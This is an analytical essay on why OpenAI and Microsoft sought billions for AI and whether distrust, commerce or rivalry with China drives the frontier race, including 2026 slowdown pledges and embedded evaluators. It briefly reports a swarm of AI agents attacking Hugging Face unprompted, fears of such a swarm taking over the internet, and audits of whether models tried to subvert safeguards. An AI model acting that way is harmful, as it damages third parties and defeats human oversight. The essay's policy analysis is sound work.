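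Earlier that day, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, who had since moved to Tesla, had emailed Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without "immediate and dramatic action". The chart was weak evidence for this. Karpathy had called it an imperfect measure, and Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers.

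Karpathy made a stronger case that night, based on money. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and he guessed it might now be spending $500 million a year. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned a profit of about $20 billion, so it could support DeepMind for about 2.5% of its profit even if DeepMind earned nothing. OpenAI was burning cash and had no such parent. It might even be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research, since Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

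Karpathy thought that a for-profit OpenAI could attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would distract it from research and investors might push it in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would be its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla build a self-driving car in two or three years, and the sales would pay for AI research. He could see no other way for OpenAI to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and said Karpathy was "exactly right", though Musk thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

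According to OpenAI, the merger with Tesla would have given it a budget of $1 billion right away. It would also have given Musk the control that his co-founders had refused him four months earlier. Musk and Karpathy, who worked for him, may have believed what they wrote, but neither was a neutral judge of whether Tesla was the only path. The staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left OpenAI on 20 February.

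Brockman's reply to Musk indicates that the billions OpenAI needed would come instead from investors who wanted a return. He and Sutskever had been telling potential backers that AGI could arrive within ten years. He wrote that these people had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing. In the same email, he said that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

### The capped-profit company

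By late March 2018 Altman was working on a compromise. Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies might invest for a return capped at 50 times their money, and seemed willing to do so "just for access reasons". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had already heard of OpenAI's commercial plans and wondered in an email whether its big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit business. According to GeekWire, Scott testified in 2026 that he had been thinking of Reid Hoffman, who turned out to be investing in the new company himself.

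OpenAI announced the company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled it. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of board members could own a stake in the company, and those members could not vote when the investors' interests conflicted with OpenAI's mission.

Such a cap matters only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. That July, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, remarked that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Below the cap, OpenAI's investors had much the same reason to want profits as investors in any other company.

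OpenAI explained the change by the rising cost of research. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, it said that spending on compute across the field was growing exponentially, that it would need "many billions of dollars", and that it had been unable to raise this as a nonprofit. Altman gave Musk the same reason privately in 2022. He was trying to placate Musk, but the explanation is plausible, since even Brockman and Sutskever had hoped for only hundreds of millions in donations. Musk himself had written in December 2018 that several hundred million would not be enough. He put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant beside Google without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%", and told his former colleagues to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

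### Why Microsoft paid

In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for computing power worth about $300 million at list prices to train a team of five Dota players, according to Windows Central. Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, calculated that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue. Microsoft refused, and OpenAI used Google's cloud instead, even though its founders had wanted someone other than Google to build AGI.

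In early 2018 Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He worried mainly that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to court filings reported by GeekWire. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI.

Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), later became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. In it, Scott admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as "game-playing" stunts. The three labs had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

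Scott's main example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft knew its design but needed about six months to train its own version, because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Google had had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on one of Microsoft's measures for comparing answers to questions, and Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". Scott was "very, very worried" and thought Microsoft was several years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood and said it explained "why I want us to do this".

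Confino (2024) writes that this exchange would "kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment. But Nadella's reply suggests that he already wanted the deal, and Altman had told Musk in March that OpenAI was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment. The email is therefore better evidence of Microsoft's motive than of when it decided to invest.

Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for $1 billion that month. Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky", according to GeekWire. He also wanted Microsoft to learn from a customer's demands what kind of data centres to build. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to develop the technology itself. Hood expected Microsoft to make money mainly from OpenAI's use of Azure.

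In the public parts of the email, Scott describes only commercial worries, about search, email and data centres. He does not suggest there that Google would misuse AGI, and he mentions DeepMind only as an example of ambition. Redactions cover most of the email's four pages, so he may have had other worries.

Nadella testified in 2026 that Google had been Microsoft's main competitor in AI since it bought DeepMind in 2014, according to People Matters. If so, the sale alarmed Microsoft as well as Musk, though for a different reason. Microsoft's behaviour gives this only limited support. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Nadella complained to his team about Amazon, whose cloud business seemed to have "sneaked in" as a donor. Microsoft agreed in 2016 to supply OpenAI with heavily discounted computing power, but it turned down the much larger Dota request the next year. Nadella may have been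 describing 2014 in light of the later rivalry. He also described OpenAI as a laboratory that no one else was willing to fund, as GeekWire reports, although Zilis had told Musk in 2018 about several interested companies, which may never have made offers.

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the $1 billion investment on 22 July 2019. According to Fortune (2019), the money went to OpenAI's for-profit arm, Azure became OpenAI's cloud provider, and Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling the technology. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the investors' capital, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions, including any merger. OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a careful rival to avoid a race, but it would now need consent from Microsoft, which had invested because it was losing to Google.

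### The reasons recorded at the time

Wanting to "keep up with Google" is weak evidence of motive, because a frightened founder and an ordinary competitor would both say it. The table therefore lists a reason as distrust only if someone objected to what another person or company might do with AGI, or to how much power they would have.

| Decision | Distrust | Commerce | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy many more GPUs (July 2017) | None stated | None stated | None stated |
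| Plan a for-profit company (July to September 2017) | None stated | Returns for Brockman and Sutskever; money for Musk's Mars city | "Another reason", according to Musk |
| Refuse Musk's terms (September 2017) | Fear of a dictatorship under Musk | Brockman's worry about "the economics" | None stated |
| Propose joining Tesla (January 2018) | The need for a counterweight to Google | Revenue from self-driving cars | None stated |
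| Create the capped-profit company (March 2019) | None stated | Returns to attract investors and staff | None stated |
| Invest $1 billion (Microsoft, July 2019) | None stated | Google's better products; revenue for Azure | None stated |

China appears only once, as an additional reason. Distrust appears less often than the emails of 2015 and 2016 might suggest, and it is expressed most clearly toward Musk. This may be partly because people who agree about a danger don't repeat it in every memo. Musk's 2018 emails clearly show that he still dreaded a future controlled by Google.

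The most common reason for seeking billions, the need for compute, does not fall under fear, greed or curiosity. Anyone who accepted Sutskever's memo would have needed billions to build AGI, whatever their motive. Fear of Google probably helps explain why the founders would not wait for computing to get cheaper, and why they thought a smaller laboratory was not worth having.

But OpenAI still needed billions of dollars for chips. Musk had tried to fund it as a charity and then to attach it to Tesla, but neither attempt raised that much. OpenAI got the money when Microsoft concluded that it was losing to Google in its own business. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would probably have built its own models, as Gates wanted, but Scott estimated that it would have started years behind.

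## Whether distrust between laboratories still drives the race

People who helped build OpenAI later founded three of its rivals: Anthropic in 2021, xAI in 2023 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Altman had argued in 2015 that because nobody could stop AGI, someone other than Google should build it first. If distrust kept driving the race, we would expect the founders of the newer laboratories to have made a similar argument about OpenAI.

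### Three laboratories that came out of OpenAI

Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain before he became OpenAI's vice-president of research and helped develop its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Singju Post (2025). He left OpenAI with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. They say they wanted a different approach to making AI safe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Amodei told CBS that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, which is much the same complaint that OpenAI's founders had made about Google.

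Musk's case for xAI was closer to Altman's. In March 2023 he founded the company and signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In April he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking company and was training its AI to lie. He wanted to build a truth-seeking AI, which he thought would spare humanity because it would find people interesting. In July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so xAI would build it. He may have meant all of this, but he would also have gained if OpenAI had paused while he was hiring.

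In November 2023 Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, but Altman returned within days. In June 2024 Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, without criticising any laboratory by name. They promised to work on a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people, so that product launches and short-term commercial pressure would not distract them. They also planned to advance its capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

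All three founders thought the existing laboratories were not good enough, but for different reasons. Musk objected to the people in charge and to what they were teaching their AI. Sutskever objected to commercial pressure, so his reason for leaving is also some evidence for the commercial explanation. Amodei objected to how OpenAI approached safety.

Anthropic is the best evidence that distrust still created competitors, because its founders left OpenAI before ChatGPT had shown how much money a chatbot could attract. Musk and Sutskever started their companies later, when investors were eager to fund well-known AI researchers, so ambition alone could explain their decisions.

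### The defence of a careful laboratory at the front

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that he wants to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He thinks a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Competitors can copy its safety methods once it publishes them, and researchers who want a responsible employer give other companies a reason to match it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in those practices.

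This improves on Altman's argument because it responds to the objection that a new competitor makes everyone hurry. In the earlier invented example, a careful newcomer raised the overall risk of disaster from 20% to 25% by starting a race with Google. But if Google copies enough of the newcomer's precautions to cut its own risk by more than ten points, the overall risk falls below 20%. The defence depends on how far rivals copy such precautions, and most of Amodei's evidence for that copying is his own recollection of what recruits achieved.

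Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but it also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's rivals then copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which would give Anthropic less need to be first.

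Anthropic has sometimes taken a harder line. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of the company's conduct compiled by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. The list includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and its removal of a safety policy commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or time, such as delaying its model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Together, the lists describe a company that will give up money or time for safety as long as it does not expect to lose its place at the front.

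### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations of the race make different predictions about what would persuade the laboratories to slow down.

| Main cause of the race | If laboratories can check one another | If a law slows every American laboratory | If the United States and China agree on limits they can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust between laboratories | They slow down by choice | They welcome the law | Little changes |
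| Commerce | They keep racing and guard their secrets | They slow down because they must, and lobby over the terms | They slow down if their governments enforce the limits |
| Rivalry with China | They keep racing | They object that China will overtake them | They slow down |

By December 2026 only the first of these conditions had been met, and only in part. Even a complete system of checks would not perfectly test whether distrust drives the race. An inspector can find out whether a laboratory tests its AI properly, which should calm a rival that fears carelessness, but not what the laboratory's leaders would do with AGI. In the race model, laboratories are willing to cut corners to win because they fear what a rival would do with AGI.

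### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

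Amodei saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a similar argument for racing, that safety research may need more capable systems to study, so slower development would also slow safety research. Amodei now thinks this argument supports slowing down, since current models give researchers plenty to study. He estimated that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

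His plan had three steps:

1. Each laboratory gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

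The steps correspond loosely to the three explanations of the race. The first would reassure laboratories that distrust each other, the second would stop a company from gaining customers by refusing to slow down, and the third would deal with China. Amodei evidently thinks all three causes matter, and he thinks addressing the second requires a law. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him as writing that regulation is the most effective method because it covers companies that are "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

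Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much smaller concession than slowing research, because a laboratory could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that Hassabis also expressed support.

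Zuckerberg was less willing. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. In August he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis had distrusted one another for a decade, so their agreement is some evidence that old hostility need not prevent a slowdown. The evidence is weak because most of them gave up nothing by agreeing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster.

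President Trump rejected the idea. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he called the fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he presented a voluntary accord, which the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed. A CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), quotes the accord's advice to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and Trump's praise for the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

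Trump's refusal is fairly strong evidence that rivalry with China now keeps the American government from slowing the race. It is weaker evidence of why the companies hurry, because it did not stop any of them from training their next models more slowly. Without the government's help, however, companies that agreed on a common pace might have broken competition law.

### Whether the outside evaluators got in

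OpenAI and Anthropic had inspected each other once before. In August 2025 they published the results of running their safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models behaved worryingly in some tests, especially when someone tried to misuse them, but that OpenAI's reasoning models did as well as Anthropic's or better. Direct competitors can evidently check each other and publish a fair result. But neither company gave up much by running such tests, and neither learned from them how fast the other was progressing.

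Embedded evaluators could find out far more. The first one Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, a doubtful choice because the two companies already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, some evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

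On 15 October Anthropic announced a more convincing arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto their findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could object to in public. Other evaluators had less favorable terms. SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological weapons, needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

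OpenAI took longer and gave less. That autumn it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would place six people inside the company for four months to assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's models had tried to subvert its safeguards. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but could not ask it to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

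These terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company had not approved. None of the four could read staff's internal messages to one another, as the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thought it absurd to compare assessors to employees if the assessors could discuss the company's work only with people on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the assessments over time.

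Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators, also concludes that the agreements do not meet the September pledge. OpenAI linked them to the White House accord, which is less demanding than the pledge.

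Outside evaluators had therefore entered two laboratories by the end of November. Anthropic came fairly close to keeping its promise, and OpenAI kept part of it. Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced anything similar by then.

This moderately supports the commercial explanation. Before the agreements, according to Reuters, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Both had secrets to protect, yet Anthropic gave METR much more than OpenAI did, so the attitudes of a company's leaders must matter too.

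The distrust explanation has not yet been tested fairly. OpenAI's assessors are studying how its models behave and whether its safeguards work, and their reports may not show Google or Anthropic whether OpenAI has slowed down. The assessors may also struggle to learn enough. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than people's.

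A rival might also doubt the evaluator's independence. The American Conservative objects that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. But OpenAI also chose METR, which suggests it does not regard METR as working for Anthropic.

### Who slowed down

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the announcement, says the delay was meant to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and similar work and was moving more than a hundred others. If its safety measures were still inadequate in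 January, it would wait longer.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a laboratory slowing down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In a pure prisoner's dilemma, a company would not have slowed down, because it would gain by racing whatever the others did. Anthropic had just gone public, so its leaders had new investors to please. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian article that cites CNBC, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 5% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but the delay does not seem to have deterred them.

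Anthropic slowed its training more than its sales. The same article reports that the company had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they meant to slow their work but not stop it.

When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now also waits 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors, so that people have time to study it first. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is thus less than a quarter of the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. A company in an assurance game would behave this way, because it wants to go slowly but cannot do so alone for long. A company that cared only about profit might also ask for a law while doing little itself, but it would have less reason to postpone its own training.

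Critics of Amodei think he would profit from the law he supports. Large companies can afford audits and lawyers that a start-up cannot, so The American Conservative expects his rules to create a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they caught up. The rules could then protect the companies already there. He could support this law out of self-interest or sincere worry, so his support is weak evidence of either.

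Google's conduct fits the commercial explanation better. Freedom Bunker, which reposts material from elsewhere and should be treated with some caution, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had supported the call to slow down. Google had not promised to release fewer models, and it had probably begun training these before September. But if Google had mainly feared careless rivals, it would have had good reason to respond to Anthropic's restraint with some of its own, and it does not seem to have announced any.

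### China as a reason not to slow down

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Anthropic has warned in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that if China overtakes the United States, the best models will make "automated repression at scale" possible. Amodei therefore wants to slow down while keeping China behind. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against model theft.

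The size of Anthropic's lead suggests that its American rivals limit it more than China does. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over OpenAI or Google, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. If China were the only worry, every American laboratory could delay by six weeks and keep most of its lead. They have not all done so, which is moderate evidence that competition among American companies matters more.

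According to thezvi, OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. A laboratory that hurried mostly because it feared a Chinese lead should want to keep them, so this is another sign that not every company's warnings about China reflect its main concern.

Distrust between laboratories now extends to China. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that if he stopped working, other companies would develop the same technology anyway, so he had to join "the cruel arms race". He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply with everyone. He especially did not want Anthropic to control AGI, and gave this fear as a reason for joining DeepSeek and staying there. He compared Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison that ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* condemns.

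Liu makes the same argument Altman made in 2015, with Anthropic in Google's place, and in the race model his enmity would be close to 1. He is one employee, and DeepSeek has not endorsed his post, but ChinaTalk found that comments from Chinese technologists were overwhelmingly supportive. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Outside evaluators at American laboratories would do little to change either view, since Liu objects to who would own the technology.

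Researchers have begun to model when two such rivals could both hold back. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models two players, a leader and a laggard. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. In some conditions both pause, and in others both race. In a third case, which resembles the assurance game, both would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In a fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

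The columnist places Amodei's plan in the last case, because it assumes that China will not stop. In the model, the side that is behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting off its chips does not have that effect. If that is right, Amodei has put too much weight on chips and too little on persuading Chinese leaders that the danger is real. Trump's claim that the winner takes everything makes an agreement even harder, because in the model either side would pause under fewer conditions when the winner's advantage is bigger.

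In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Information about accidents could make both governments more afraid of the technology, which would be desirable according to the model. But the hotline does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it does not test whether American laboratories would slow down if China did.

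A limit on the speed of AI development would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a more capable AI looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a laboratory would still need an agreed measure of speed, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.
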